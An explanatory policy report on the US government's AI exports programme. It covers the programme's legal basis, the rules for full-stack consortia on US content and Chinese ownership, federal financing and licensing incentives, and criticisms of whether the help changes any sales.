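# US AI exports with safety and security conditions: government programmes and technology diplomacy

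## How the United States came to promote AI exports

Since July 2025 the United States government has had a policy of helping American companies sell artificial intelligence (AI) abroad. Officials introduce sellers to foreign governments, refer them to public lenders and promise priority review of their export licence applications. In return, they expect the companies to guard what they sell against theft and misuse. The main programme is the American AI Exports Program, renamed the American SI Exports Program in autumn 2026 (the Exports programme). The United States has also made agreements with other governments, above all on chips for the Gulf states. Companies must also follow export licence rules that predate the programme, and they risk prosecution if they break them.

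AI exports can come with security and safety requirements. Security standards require someone to protect chips, models, data or buildings from theft, smuggling or sabotage. Safety standards cover whether anyone has tested the model for dangerous abilities and whether its safeguards hold. The difference matters in practice because a data centre with armed guards and excellent encryption can still serve a model that helps a customer write malware.

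### What the seller still controls after a sale

AI leaves the country in several forms, and the form largely decides what the seller can do if the buyer misuses it.

As with ordinary goods, the manufacturer of the chips that train and run large models has little practical control over them after the sale. The buyer can resell them, ship them to a third country or rent out their computing power to strangers. Officials call it diversion when chips reach a person or place that the rules do not allow. US law still applies to the chips after they are sold. American licence rules cover re-export and transfer within a country as well as the first shipment, and in November 2026 the Commerce Department extended them to cover whom a data centre abroad later serves with its chips, in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). The maker of a server,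 the finished machine with the chips inside, has slightly more leverage because the buyer comes back for parts, repairs and software updates.

Cloud computing gives customers remote access to chips, which means they use the chips from a distance without possessing them. The provider keeps the hardware and rents out time on it, so it can find out who holds an account and close that account, but it cannot easily tell what a customer is computing.

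Model weights are the numbers that a model learns in training and needs in order to work. They are stored in a file that can be copied perfectly. Developers of open-weight models publish their weights and cannot recall them, and anyone who downloads them can train the safeguards away. The developer of a closed model does not publish its weights but may place a copy in a foreign data centre to serve customers there. It keeps control of the weights unless someone steals that copy.

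A seller keeps the most control when it offers access to a model through an interface. The customer sends a request over the internet and receives an answer, while the weights stay on machines that the developer controls. The developer can log requests, refuse some of them, quickly tighten the safeguards or cut the customer off. Control over an application, such as a program that drafts a hospital's records, depends on how the application gets its model. A program that calls a model through an interface stops working when the developer closes the account, whereas one that runs on downloaded open weights keeps working.

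Much therefore depends on who owns and runs the data centre, and on whether the buyer takes only the hardware or also the models and applications. The Exports programme began with the full-stack package, in which a consortium of companies offers hardware, cloud, data, models, security and applications together. *Promoting the Stack*, a paper from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, argued that this package has a security advantage because the risk of diversion falls steeply if American chips run only American models, for applications that the seller named in advance. But the paper also noted that AI is a general-purpose technology, that companies seldom build a data centre for a fixed list of uses, and that it was unclear whether a consortium could allow other uses of its capacity.

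### Control and promotion

Two offices of the Commerce Department deal with AI exports. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) controls exports. Where its rules require a licence, selling without one is illegal, and BIS can refuse the licence or attach conditions to it. The International Trade Administration promotes exports and has no power to block them. It has staff in some 80 foreign markets, finds buyers for American firms and argues their case with foreign governments.

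The US government has long promoted exports on a large scale. According to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Department of Commerce Shatters Records with $383 Billion in Advocacy Commercial Deals* (2026), American companies won $383 billion in deals with help from the International Trade Administration's Advocacy Center between 20 January 2025 and October 2026, more than five times the total for the same period of the Biden presidency. The figure is not specific to AI, and it includes every deal the government backed, whether or not the company would have won it alone.

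Three more bodies take part:

- The State Department leads the diplomacy and chairs the Economic Diplomacy Action Group, a committee that coordinates federal finance for exports.
- The Export-Import Bank makes and guarantees loans that help foreign customers buy American goods and services.
- The International Development Finance Corporation invests in projects abroad, mostly in poorer countries, and insures them against political risk.

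Conditions on a sale have more force in a BIS licence than when they are attached to the trade administration's help. Breaking the terms of a licence is illegal, but a company that dislikes the trade administration's terms can sell without its help.

### The AI Diffusion Rule

The Biden administration's last major step on AI exports was a new set of controls. On 13 January 2025, a week before Joe Biden left office, BIS issued the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, usually known as the AI Diffusion Rule. According to the law firm Steptoe's *Trump Administration Charts New Path on AI Export Controls*, the rule introduced a worldwide licence requirement for certain advanced chips and the first American export controls on model weights.

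The Diffusion Rule sorted countries by trust. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Issued Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Export*, it exempted eighteen allies, including Britain, Japan and South Korea, from its restrictions, capped how much about 120 countries could import, and barred China, Russia, Iran and North Korea from importing at all. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* notes that BIS also set security requirements for storing advanced chips. A trusted company could earn standing approval as a "universal validated end user" and build data centres in many countries without a licence for each shipment. The idea of trading access for security therefore predates the Exports programme, which IAPS thought might grow into the Trump administration's lighter version of the same approach.

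Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply, but on 13 May the new administration announced that it would rescind the rule, on the grounds that it would have stifled American innovation and damaged relations with other countries. The second objection had some basis, as the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, also wrote of a backlash among allies and partners (CNAS, 2025). The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) told its enforcement officers not to enforce the rule, but did not formally rescind it until 19 November 2026. BIS did so as part of the new licence rule, where it noted that the old rule had never been enforced.

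After the Diffusion Rule ended in May 2025, older rules still required export licences for China and a number of other countries, including Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. Those two governments therefore still had licences to negotiate when they agreed with Donald Trump that month on large purchases of American chips.

### The Action Plan and Executive Order 14320

The administration set out its replacement policy in July 2025 in *America's AI Action Plan* (The White House, 2025). The White House reasoned that whoever has the largest AI ecosystem "will set global AI standards" and gain military and economic benefits. One of the plan's three parts covers international policy. It aims to spread American systems, hardware and standards around the world and to stop adversaries from "free-riding" on American innovation. The listed actions begin with exports to allies and partners, and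 go on to stricter enforcement of chip controls and closing loopholes in them.

The plan called for an export programme in the Commerce Department to collect full-stack proposals from industry. Other agencies would then help arrange deals that meet "U.S.-approved security requirements and standards". The exports were meant for countries willing to join "America's AI alliance". The law firm Crowell & Moring pointed out that the plan does not define this phrase, and guessed that the security requirements would resemble those of the Gulf deals.

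Trump gave the programme its legal basis on 23 July 2025 with Executive Order 14320, *Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack* (Federal Register, 2025). The order's stated aims are to extend American leadership in AI, make other countries less dependent on AI from America's adversaries, and spread American standards and governance models worldwide. Trump gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to set up the programme and invite proposals. Each proposal had to cover the full AI technology stack, name its target countries, explain who would build, own and operate the data centres, list the federal help the companies wanted, and comply with export controls. The Secretary would choose among the proposals in consultation with other departments.

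The order is unclear about which governance models it means. On foreign regulation, it instructs the State Department to help partner countries create "pro-innovation" rules and to study regulations that put American products at a disadvantage. These instructions are aimed at removing obstacles, and the order contains no American model of AI oversight that another country could copy.

Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, explained the reason for offering bundles at a Washington think tank event. He said that foreign governments, especially in poorer countries, struggle to choose among the many American products, while Chinese companies sell simple turnkey packages. IAPS, which reported the remark, thought the administration was probably also concerned that American firms, left to themselves, may neglect markets that bring in little revenue but matter to foreign policy. IAPS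 also noted that the administration wants allies to build on American technology, but a package that includes everything from the chips to the finished application leaves them little to build.

### From the order to the first 33 packages

The Commerce Department announced the programme on 21 October 2025, the last of the 90 days. It began with a request for information, in which officials sought the public's views on export priorities, federal support and international standards, according to Mondaq's *White House Pursues Multilateral Approach to AI Leadership Amid Trade Negotiations*. Companies asked for more time, and the department extended the response period on 17 November, according to the International Trade Administration's *Press Releases*.

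The Department of Commerce opened its call for proposals on 1 April 2026 and closed it on 30 June. William Kimmitt, the under secretary who heads the International Trade Administration, said in its *Department of Commerce Begins Inaugural Call for Proposals* (2026) that he wanted the next generation of AI infrastructure to rest on "American technology, standards, and values". The call was for standing teams with a general offer, and they did not need a particular buyer in mind. Packages that the department designated would go on a "menu" for American officials to present abroad. Companies had submitted 78 applications by the deadline, according to the agency's *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion, Next Steps* (2026), issued on 6 July.

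Selection took longer than planned. The International Trade Administration planned to check each proposal for completeness within 14 business days and decide within another 60 days (*American AI Exports Program; Call for Proposals for Pre-Set Consortia*, 2026). On that timetable, a complete proposal submitted on the final day would have received a decision in the second half of September. The department published its first list on 16 November. The list contained 33 packages (Stan, *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia*, 2026). Since this was only the first group, the remaining applicants may still be selected.

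A second phase opened on 30 November for companies that want support for a single deal. They need not offer the full stack. The argument that bundles reduce diversion does not apply to a sale of, say, servers alone, so such deals need other protection against diversion.

The programme also changed its name between the applications and the first list. In Executive Order 14434, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (The White House, 2026), Trump told federal agencies on 29 September 2026 to write "Super Intelligence", or SI, instead of "artificial intelligence". The legal definition did not change. Stanciuc's *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* (2026) reported that the instruction covers letters, websites and policy documents but exempts old rules, contracts and grants, and that Kratsios had 60 days to draft a definition for Congress. The order is why the programme's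 new title includes "SI", and why the office that took in the applications as the National AI Center is now the International Trade Administration's *National SI Center* (2026). Elsewhere "superintelligence" usually means a machine far more capable than any human being, but the official term covers everything from a simple chatbot to the most advanced model.

### Which standards, and for whom?

The Action Plan's phrase about "U.S.-approved" requirements offers help in exchange for security, but neither the plan's sentence nor the executive order names any standards. The order requires each package to include "measures to ensure the security and cybersecurity of AI models and systems", and it leaves the companies to propose them. The April 2026 call added some American cybersecurity frameworks, along with "comparable" ones, as reference points. All of this language concerns security, and none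 of it addresses how a model should behave or who should test it before a foreign ministry uses it.

It is also unclear whom the standards bind. The companies describe their own measures to win a designation, possibly before they have a buyer. Any duty on the foreign firm that will run the data centre has to come later, from a contract, a licence or an agreement between governments. Outsiders cannot sue to enforce the order, because it contains the usual clause that it creates no enforceable rights against the government.

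IAPS read the programme as an attempt to generalise from the Gulf deals, but found the analogy weak because Saudi Arabia and the Emirates needed US permission to get their chips. A company that can export without a licence can turn down both the programme's help and its conditions, and IAPS found it hard to say what difference the programme would make in those cases. It expected the programme to appeal most to companies selling to countries for which they need a US export licence, where a faster decision would justify a good deal of paperwork.

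## What an export package is and how it is chosen

The Commerce Department set the rules for export packages in its April 2026 call for proposals. The rules apply to the standing teams, which the department calls pre-set consortia. Most concern where products come from and who owns the companies that make them, and a few concern how the companies protect what they sell.

### Five layers and a lead company

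A pre-set consortium must be able to supply five layers of technology. The Department of Commerce's *AI Consortia*, a guide for applicants, describes them in everyday terms:

- The hardware layer is the data centre itself, with its cooling, chips, servers, storage and networking equipment. Under the call, cloud services belong here too.
- The data layer consists of tools for collecting, cleaning and labelling the data that models use.
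- The model layer holds the AI models, which may be large general ones or smaller specialised ones.
- The security layer protects the models, the data and the machines.
- The application layer is the finished product, such as a program that helps doctors write records.

The department promised to interpret these layers broadly, so that companies could offer products that work in practice. A consortium has to offer all five layers, but buyers can choose which ones they want. For example, a foreign ministry that already has a data centre may buy only the model and the application.

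A consortium needs no particular legal form or number of members. One company can supply several layers and can join several consortia. The largest supplier by value in each layer must be a member, but smaller suppliers can stay outside. On this wording, a company could apply alone if it were the largest supplier in every layer. Applicants must describe the main outside suppliers of hardware, data tools and applications, but they need not name every subcontractor or every local firm that will install and maintain the system. Officials expect members to have agreements with one another but, according to the Department of Commerce's *FAQs*, only encourage applicants to supply evidence of this.

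One company, the anchor member, leads the consortium, submits the proposal and deals with the government. It must have experience of selling abroad, and its legal home and main place of business must be in the United States. The American subsidiary of a Japanese or German group can be an ordinary member but not an anchor member, even if all its staff and factories are in the United States.

### How much of the hardware must be American?

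Commerce presumes that a package has enough US content if American content makes up at least 51% of the value of its hardware. The calculation excludes the other four layers.

A hypothetical package costs $100 million, of which $80 million is hardware. For 51% of the hardware to be US content, the consortium needs $40.8 million of it. If the chips cost $50 million, and an American company designed them in California but had them made in Taiwan, reaching 51% depends on whether the design work counts as US content.

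| Hardware | Price | US content if chip design does not count | US content if chip design counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | $50m | $0 | $30m |
| Rest of the servers | $14m | $9m | $9m |
| Networking and storage | $10m | $7m | $7m |
| Power and cooling | $6m | $6m | $6m |
| Total | $80m | $22m (27.5%) | $52m (65%) |

Commerce took its definition of US content from the test it already uses for companies that pay for its export promotion services. The definition covers value from manufacturing in the United States, including American inputs, assembly and services "associated with the manufacturing". It does not mention design, so an applicant could argue that a chip's design is an American input, and a strict official could reply that the manufacturing took place in Taiwan. The package in the example passes if officials accept at least $18.8 million of the chips' price, about 38%, as American.

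Whether the content rule counts where a chip is designed or only where it is made also affects what the rule can achieve. Dean Ball, the main staff author of Executive Order 14320, explained the order's aims after leaving government, in Hyperdimensional's *Don't Overthink "The AI Stack"*. One aim was to signal to TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips, that it should keep expanding production in the United States. A strict reading of the rule would support that aim, because moving production to an American factory would be the surest way to pass. If design counts, chips made in Taiwan can already pass, so companies have no reason under the rule to move production.

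Cloud services fit the formula even less well. A customer who rents computing power pays for a service, and the call does not explain how to divide that payment between American and foreign manufacturing.

The 51% figure is closer to a shortcut for applicants than to a minimum. Officials may designate a package that falls short or ask the consortium to adjust it, and a package that passes has no automatic right to designation. CyberScoop's *Commerce setting up new AI export regime* concluded that the wording gives officials wide latitude.

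### Countries of concern

The rule against certain foreign companies is much firmer. A consortium may not include any member, subcontractor or local partner that is based in a "country of concern" or has majority owners from one. The term comes from the defence authorisation act for 2026, and the main target is China. The law firm Simpson Thacher (2026) says the eligibility rules centre on the near-total exclusion of Chinese technology and companies, including those of Hong Kong and Macau. CyberScoop also gives Russia as an example of a country of concern.

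The exclusion is near-total rather than total because of the hardware layer. Applicants must disclose any hardware from a company in a country of concern, a requirement that would make little sense if such hardware always disqualified a package. Some Chinese parts, perhaps a cooling pump or a power supply, are presumably allowed as long as their maker is an ordinary supplier and not a subcontractor. The call does not define the difference between the two, which a consortium with many small suppliers would need to know.

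### Whose models qualify?

Americans must own and control at least 51% of the company that owns a model's intellectual property, and no country of concern may own or control that company. For other companies, the call refers to a majority stake held from a country of concern. It omits the word "majority" for model owners, so a smaller Chinese stake that gave control could also disqualify a developer. A developer incorporated in the US but mostly owned by foreign investors would also fail, because the rule covers ownership as well as place of incorporation.

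An open-weight model may have a foreign owner if a company that meets both ownership tests deploys, integrates, fine-tunes, secures and supports the model as part of the package. Fine-tuning means training a finished model further for a particular purpose. Models from countries of concern do not qualify for this exception.

| Model | Can a package include it? |
|---|---|
| Closed model from a developer in majority American ownership | Yes, for any market |
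| Closed model from a French developer | Only by special exception, in a package for France |
| French open-weight model that a US company services | Yes, for any market |
| Chinese open-weight model that a US company services | No |
| US company's fine-tuned version of a Chinese open-weight model | Unclear, but probably not |

The alternative route admits the French open-weight model, whose developer fails the test of American ownership, once an American company takes on the deployment, security and support. American diplomats could then present it to a ministry in Morocco as part of an American package. The American company would charge for its services, but the French developer might earn nothing, because anyone can download the weights. A closed model from the same developer could not go to Morocco under the programme. The ownership rules therefore make it easier to promote a foreign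 model whose developer can no longer recall it than one whose developer can still cut a customer off. Requiring an American company to provide security and support partly makes up for this, at least while the customer keeps using that company.

The rules are less clear about fine-tuned Chinese models. Suppose an American company downloads a Chinese model, trains it further on medical texts and sells the result under its own name. The call bars open-weight models "developed by" companies in countries of concern, but it does not define development or mention models built on other models. The American company could argue that it developed the new version. Officials would have good reason to disagree, since most of the model's abilities would come from the Chinese original and the executive order aims to reduce dependence on adversaries' AI. But they would first have to learn of the model's Chinese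 origin, and although applicants must give information about ownership, they are not expressly required to say which earlier model a fine-tuned one came from.

### National Champion Enterprises

In exceptional cases, Commerce can let a foreign company supply the largest share of the hardware layer, or supply the models, even though the package then fails the usual tests. It calls such a company a National Champion Enterprise. The applicant has to name the company and explain why its participation serves American interests. Officials decide case by case.

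The exception applies only to packages for the company's home country. A consortium could offer France a package with a French company's closed model, or offer South Korea one built mainly on Korean hardware, but it could not sell either package elsewhere under this exception. This suits governments that want a domestic company to play a substantial part in their AI systems. It helps the foreign company much less, because the company gets American help only in its home market, which it already knows best.

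The exception does not cover companies from countries of concern. It also does not relax the rules for the data, security and application layers, where companies from other foreign countries can already take part.

### How officials decide

The rules on hardware, models, anchor members and countries of concern are all based on origin or ownership. The application covers conduct in two ways. The anchor member must describe the package's privacy and security measures and the cybersecurity standards they would meet. It must also describe how the consortium complies with export controls and identify any products, destinations or users that might raise a problem. Much of this information is preliminary because the consortium may not have a buyer yet.

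Once a package is eligible, the Secretary of Commerce decides whether designating it would be in the national interest. The Secretary consults the departments of State, War and Energy and the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. There is no fixed scoring formula. Officials consider four things, and may give them different weight for different packages and markets:

- whether the package complies with the programme's rules
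- whether it would advance the aims of Executive Order 14320
- how it stands on national security, including who would use the products and for what
- how its cybersecurity is designed and how well this matches American or comparable standards

The department's FAQs give one example of a national security problem. Officials may reject a package if people associated with a member company are under criminal investigation or indictment over export controls. This is the clearest case in which a company's past conduct can count against it.

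Commerce set no limit on the number of packages and promised to designate every one it found to be in the national interest. It aimed to decide within 60 days, but this was not a binding deadline, as the wait for the November list showed. The department promised to notify unsuccessful applicants, though it did not promise to give reasons, and allowed them to submit a revised proposal that explains what has changed.

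Every applicant must name a target market and identify the foreign competition there. A package has a stronger case if buyers in that market are choosing between American technology and technology from a country of concern, and if American help could affect their choice. Officials can still designate a package for any foreign market.

Just Security's *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program* (2026) criticised this procedure for leaving the strategy to the applicants. Commerce had not named priority countries or defined the national interest, and had explained the four considerations in fewer than 70 words. The article urged the department to publish a list of large countries that might otherwise come to depend on Chinese AI. It also noted that the first project marketed under the programme was a data centre in South Korea, a close ally where American companies already do business.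 Officials may have good reasons to keep their preferences private, since few governments would want to be on a public list of countries that America fears losing to China. But officials could explain the criteria more fully without naming countries, which would give companies a better idea of what to propose.

### The first 33 packages

The packages on Commerce's first list have only 19 anchor members in total, because several companies lead more than one consortium, according to IANS's *Indian American-led firms in US AI export push* (2026). The anchor members include Microsoft, IBM, the cybersecurity company Palo Alto Networks and the data company Snowflake. Salesforce, the customer-management software company, also leads a package. A company evidently does not have to make chips or be a leading model developer to head a consortium.

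Salesforce's package runs on American infrastructure through Hyperforce, the company's own cloud architecture. Stan reported that Informatica software manages the data and that the customer uses AI agents running on models from Salesforce or other companies. As described, the hardware layer is a cloud service, so the exporter may not have to ship any chips. That greatly reduces the risk of diversion and lets Salesforce close a customer's account. The 33 packages can therefore differ considerably in what they send abroad, and some may need no export licence for chips.

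The National Champion Enterprises in the call for proposals are foreign, but they could be confused with the administration's AI "national champions", which are American companies. On the day Commerce published the list, *Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic to be AI 'national champions'* (Stan, 2026) cited a Wall Street Journal report that the administration planned to name more than two dozen of these American champions and help them sell abroad.

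### Single deals without the full stack

Commerce uses the term "on-demand consortia" for the teams that apply in the second phase. Each has to cover only the layers its deal requires. A company that makes only hospital software could apply with a foreign hospital as its customer, without having to find partners to supply chips and data tools the hospital does not want.

Officials also judge different things in the two phases. They assess a pre-set consortium's general offer and the companies behind it, while for a single deal they can ask who the buyer is, where the equipment will be located and who will run it. Those details matter far more for security, but Commerce wrote the April tests of content and ownership for pre-set consortia and left the rules for single deals to separate notices or guidance.

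Just Security had recommended in June that the department favour single deals unless it gave the standing consortia clearer direction. It suggested that companies identify the obstacle to a sale and explain how the government could remove it. For a few important deals, it proposed that American officials turn a foreign government's needs into a specification, American companies submit bids, and the foreign government choose among them.

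### Do buyers want a bundle?

Kratsios had defended bundles as an answer to China's turnkey packages, and Just Security accepted part of this argument. A bundle suits inexperienced customers who would struggle to assemble a system themselves. A customer who has bought every layer from American companies is also less likely to switch to a Chinese supplier later.

Ball gave a different reason in Hyperdimensional. He wrote that the drafters asked for a full stack so that the United States would not help to pay for buildings full of American chips that ran Chinese models. This could have happened if the order had covered only data centres, because the programme's main purpose was to get data centres built abroad, if necessary with loans from American public lenders. Ball thought this would be a strategic loss, even though it would increase chip sales.

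Ball still came to see the consortium as a mistake. The drafters had imagined a choice between a Google option, an OpenAI option and so on, and they knew that almost no company could supply everything alone. But AI companies do not fall into separate groups. Amazon works closely with Anthropic and also sells access to many other developers' models through its cloud. He saw no reason to make the two companies choose between a joint offer and a neutral one. He proposed that individual companies apply and show that they could provide all the layers with their existing partners. Commerce kept the consortium but removed much of the difficulty by letting companies join several consortia and setting no minimum number of members.

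The definition of "stack" was also unclear. Ball recalled that companies were unhappy when Commerce asked them whether it needed clarifying, because they had been waiting for Commerce to clarify it. Axios' *Trump's AI exports program moves to the next phase* (2026) reported that delays and confusion had affected the launch.

Other critics doubted that foreign buyers wanted such large packages. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, advised Commerce to allow different sizes of package and to look for evidence of lasting demand. It warned against building more than a market can use, citing a one-gigawatt data centre that Microsoft and the Emirati company G42 had planned in Kenya and that had reportedly stalled. Just Security was more concerned that a package bearing the American government's name might put off governments that are afraid of depending on Washington. France put its national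 health data on Microsoft's cloud, but switched to a French supplier after years of controversy over whether American authorities could access the data. Foreign governments may refuse a bundle because of the same prospect of lock-in that makes it attractive to American officials.

Commerce compromised by requiring sellers to offer the full stack while letting buyers take one layer at a time. This answers much of the objection about how customers buy AI, but it removes the protection that Ball wanted. A buyer could take the American data centre and chips but run a Chinese open-weight model on them. The call bars Chinese models from the package but has no rule about what the buyer runs afterwards. If American officials want to prevent this, they have to use the terms of a licence, a loan or a contract.

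## What the government offers exporters and buyers

Incentives such as public loans or an ambassador's support make a lawful sale easier or cheaper. A company that does not get them can usually still sell, perhaps on worse terms, but it cannot lawfully sell without an export licence where the rules require one. This difference largely determines what the government can ask for in return.

Under the April 2026 call, the Exports programme gives a designated package "one or more" of four incentives, only if officials judge that this serves American interests. The incentives are introductions and advocacy abroad, a place at programme events, priority in export licensing, and priority referral to public lenders. Applicants could also ask for other help, such as political risk insurance or feasibility studies. The International Trade Administration guaranteed none of this and remained free to help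 other companies, including direct competitors.

On the programme's website, the Department of Commerce tells applicants that designated consortia "receive priority access to federal financing". The call, however, offers only priority routing of referrals. Each lender still applies its own law and credit standards, so a company would be wise to count only on the referral.

### Advocacy abroad

Commerce's Advocacy Center supports American companies bidding for foreign government contracts. It is in the same unit as the Foreign Commercial Service, the department's trade officers abroad, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. and Foreign Commercial Service*. An officer might introduce a consortium to a health ministry, and the ambassador might then argue for its bid. IAPS thought diplomats could also negotiate over foreign rules on data privacy and investment that hinder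 a sale.

Any American exporter can ask for this kind of help, so designation adds only priority. How much that priority helps depends on how officials divide their time among 33 packages, some of which presumably compete for the same customers. The call does not commit officials to any particular effort for any package.

### Priority in the licence queue

BIS decides on export licences, and designating a consortium does not change the legal grounds on which BIS can refuse a licence. Designated consortia receive priority review, which may bring an earlier decision, but the call sets no deadline for these reviews.

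Priority review helps only companies that need a licence. In November 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security added Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil to the countries for which advanced chips need a licence, but exempted chips going to companies with American headquarters that meet reporting requirements. Priority review therefore helps a company selling chips to an Indonesian telecoms operator more than before, but may not help an American cloud company equipping its own data centre in Jakarta at all.

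Faster licensing can save buyers a lot of money. If a buyer borrows $1 billion at 6% for equipment and then waits three months for a licence, it pays $15 million in interest during the wait. It also loses three months of revenue while the chips age.

### Loans and guarantees

The Export-Import Bank makes and guarantees loans to foreign buyers and insures exporters against the risks of selling abroad. Its staff can approve deals below $25 million, and its board decides on larger ones. In August 2026 the board had three voting members, the minimum it needs to vote, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Export-Import Bank* (2026). If one member left, the board could not approve large loans until the Senate confirmed a successor or, after 120 days, a temporary board stepped in.

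By law, the bank can lend only with a "reasonable assurance of repayment" and must supplement private lenders without competing with them. It also reduces its support as the foreign content of an export rises. A package built around chips from Taiwan could therefore win designation but qualify for a smaller loan. The bank has a more flexible content policy for its China and Transformational Exports Program, which covers AI and semiconductors among other fields. Congress told the bank to reserve at least 20% of its lending authority, or $27 billion, for that programme.

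The Development Finance Corporation (DFC) lends, guarantees loans and buys shares in projects abroad. Its board, chaired by the Secretary of State, approves major projects. Congress renewed the DFC in December 2025 and more than tripled its ceiling (Congressional Research Service, 2025). IAPS's 2025 figures for the DFC are therefore out of date, though those for the Export-Import Bank have barely changed.

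| | Export-Import Bank | DFC |
|---|---|---|
| Ceiling in mid-2025 | $135bn | $60bn |
| Free capacity in mid-2025 | about $101bn | $11bn |
| Ceiling in December 2026 | $135bn | $205bn |
| Latest reported exposure | $34.8bn (September 2025) | about $42bn (end of 2025) |
| Free capacity on those figures | about $100bn | about $163bn |
| New commitments, fiscal year 2025 | $8.7bn | just over $3.5bn |
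| Authority ends | 31 December 2026 | December 2031 |

The figure for the DFC's latest exposure comes from the Congressional Research Service's *DFC Shipping Reinsurance Facility*, and the figure for its new commitments comes from the Center for Global Development, a think tank. Free capacity is the ceiling minus the exposure, so it excludes deals and repayments since the date of the exposure figure. One such deal is large enough to matter, a loan of up to $10 billion that the Export-Import Bank approved in February 2026 for Project Vault, a reserve of critical minerals. It would reduce the bank's free capacity to about $90 billion.

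Neither institution is close to using its ceiling. At its 2025 pace, the Export-Import Bank would need more than eleven years to commit $100 billion, even with no repayments. The DFC made only seven new commitments in the first half of fiscal year 2026, worth $1.28 billion, and the Center for Global Development found that it was investing heavily in mining. AI projects compete with minerals, aircraft and railways for both lenders' attention. In an early digital project, the Export-Import Bank provided a $66 million guarantee for American exports to a data centre in Côte d'Ivoire.

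The Export-Import Bank's more urgent problem is that its charter expires on 31 December 2026. As of 1 December, Congress still had to decide whether to renew the charter or close the bank, Fitzgerald (2026) reported in *US Exim Bank faces December renewal deadline*. Without renewal, the bank could manage its existing loans but generally could not approve new ones, so its $100 billion of free capacity would be of no use to an AI exporter. One Senate bill would extend the charter by ten years, and another would raise the ceiling to $205 billion.

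The bank must also stop new lending if its default rate reaches 2%. The rate was about 1% in September 2025. If that is measured against total exposure, the bank had room for roughly $340 million more in defaults, so a default on one large data-centre loan could halt its new lending to every industry. A third bill would raise the limit to 4% and exclude up to $50 billion of support under the China programme from the calculation. That would make large AI loans easier to approve and expose taxpayers to more of the risk.

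The DFC may not support projects in countries of concern, and it can put no more than $20.5 billion in total into high-income countries. It can cover at most 25% of a project's cost in those countries, according to the Energy for Growth Hub, a research group. South Korea, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates count as high-income, so the DFC could provide up to $1 billion for a $4 billion data centre in any of them.

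### Political risk insurance and feasibility studies

The DFC's political risk insurance covers the owner of a data centre abroad for losses if the host government seizes the property, if the owner cannot convert local earnings into dollars, or if political violence damages the site. It does not cover losses from having too few customers. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. International Development Finance Corporation (DFC)* (2023) put the maximum cover at $1 billion. The insurance suits an American cloud company that builds and keeps its own data centre better than it suits a chip seller, which has little left to insure once it has been paid.

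A feasibility study can test for that problem before construction begins. The DFC can pay for such studies but must aim to share the cost with the recipient. The US Trade and Development Agency also funds preparatory work on projects abroad. A study costs little compared with a data centre, and it is done while designers can still add locks, access controls and separate networks cheaply. As with loans, designation does not entitle a consortium to a study or a policy, and each agency makes its own decision.

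### How much can a cheap loan buy?

Suppose a foreign buyer borrows $1 billion for ten years at one percentage point below the market rate and repays it all at the end. The buyer saves $10 million a year in interest. At a discount rate of 5%, which allows for later savings being worth less than earlier ones, the total is worth about $77 million today:

$10m × (1 − 1.05⁻¹⁰) / 0.05 ≈ $77m

If the buyer instead repays a tenth of the loan each year, the saving shrinks with the debt and is worth only about $46 million. The lender's fees reduce it further.

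If the lender requires extra guards, audits and security staff costing $12 million a year, the present value of those costs over ten years is about $93 million. That is more than the loan would save, so the buyer would do better to borrow at the market rate. At $5 million a year, or about $39 million in present value, the loan would still be worth taking under either repayment plan. If the seller pays for the security while the buyer gets the lower interest rate, they can adjust the sale price to compensate the seller.

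If the sale also needs an export licence and BIS makes the same security measures a condition of that licence, the companies will lose the whole sale if they refuse them. If together they expected to gain $300 million from the sale, they would accept the $93 million cost of the measures, with or without a cheap loan.

The Export-Import Bank may not be able to offer a discount of one percentage point, because it follows the export credit rules of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries. These rules set minimum interest rates so that governments compete less on subsidies. China is not part of this arrangement. The American discount can still be large for a buyer whom private banks consider risky, and a buyer who can't get a private loan may need the public one to go ahead with the project. Such a buyer would accept conditions that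 cost much more to meet than a buyer with several banks to choose from would.

### Would the sales have happened anyway?

Winter-Levy and Tawil argued in Just Security that the programme risked being credited mostly with deals that American companies would have closed without it. Economists use the term additionality for the extent to which support causes sales that would not otherwise have happened. Their evidence was the South Korean data centre, but one project is weak evidence about a whole programme, and they wrote before Commerce had designated any packages. They also found a weakness in the design. The call has companies state what help they want but does not require them to show that the sale depends on it.

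The objection applies more to some kinds of support than to others. The Export-Import Bank aims to support exports that would not otherwise take place, and it may ask applicants for evidence of foreign competition or a lack of private loans on competitive terms. The DFC must also complement private capital, but the Center for Global Development warned that its new deals in richer countries might meet this standard less clearly. The April call contains no comparable test for advocacy and priority licensing, only a preference for markets where American help could sway the buyer.

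Additionality also affects what the government can demand. A company that would have made the sale anyway will accept only undemanding conditions, most likely ones it already meets. The programme could then report a successful and secure export without having caused the sale or improved its security.

The administration justifies the programme by citing competition with China and the number of applications. Kimmitt said that American leadership in AI depends on exporting it to allies, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Department of Commerce Announces New American AI Exports Program Phase* (2026). On that view, a sale to South Korea serves the programme's purpose, but this does not explain why the sale needs federal help. At a House hearing on 14 July 2026, David Fogel, who heads the Foreign Commercial Service, called the contest with China "a race America has to win". He said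 that the 78 applications were about three times what officials had expected, according to IANS's *US AI Export Program Sees 78 Applications in China Tech Race* (2026). The response shows that companies think the help is worth applying for, but they might well apply even for help with a sale they expect to make anyway.

The totals for all exports are harder to interpret. The U.S. Department of Commerce reported that its $383 billion in deals included 216 signed contracts and supported 1.3 million jobs. It also reported $428 billion in deals that its clients had verified for 2025 alone. Caleb Orr, an assistant secretary of state, told the July hearing that his department had contributed to more than $515 billion in commercial gains since January 2025. Adding these figures could count the same deal twice, because both departments may have helped with it. A client's verification also does not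 show that a deal would have failed without officials' help.

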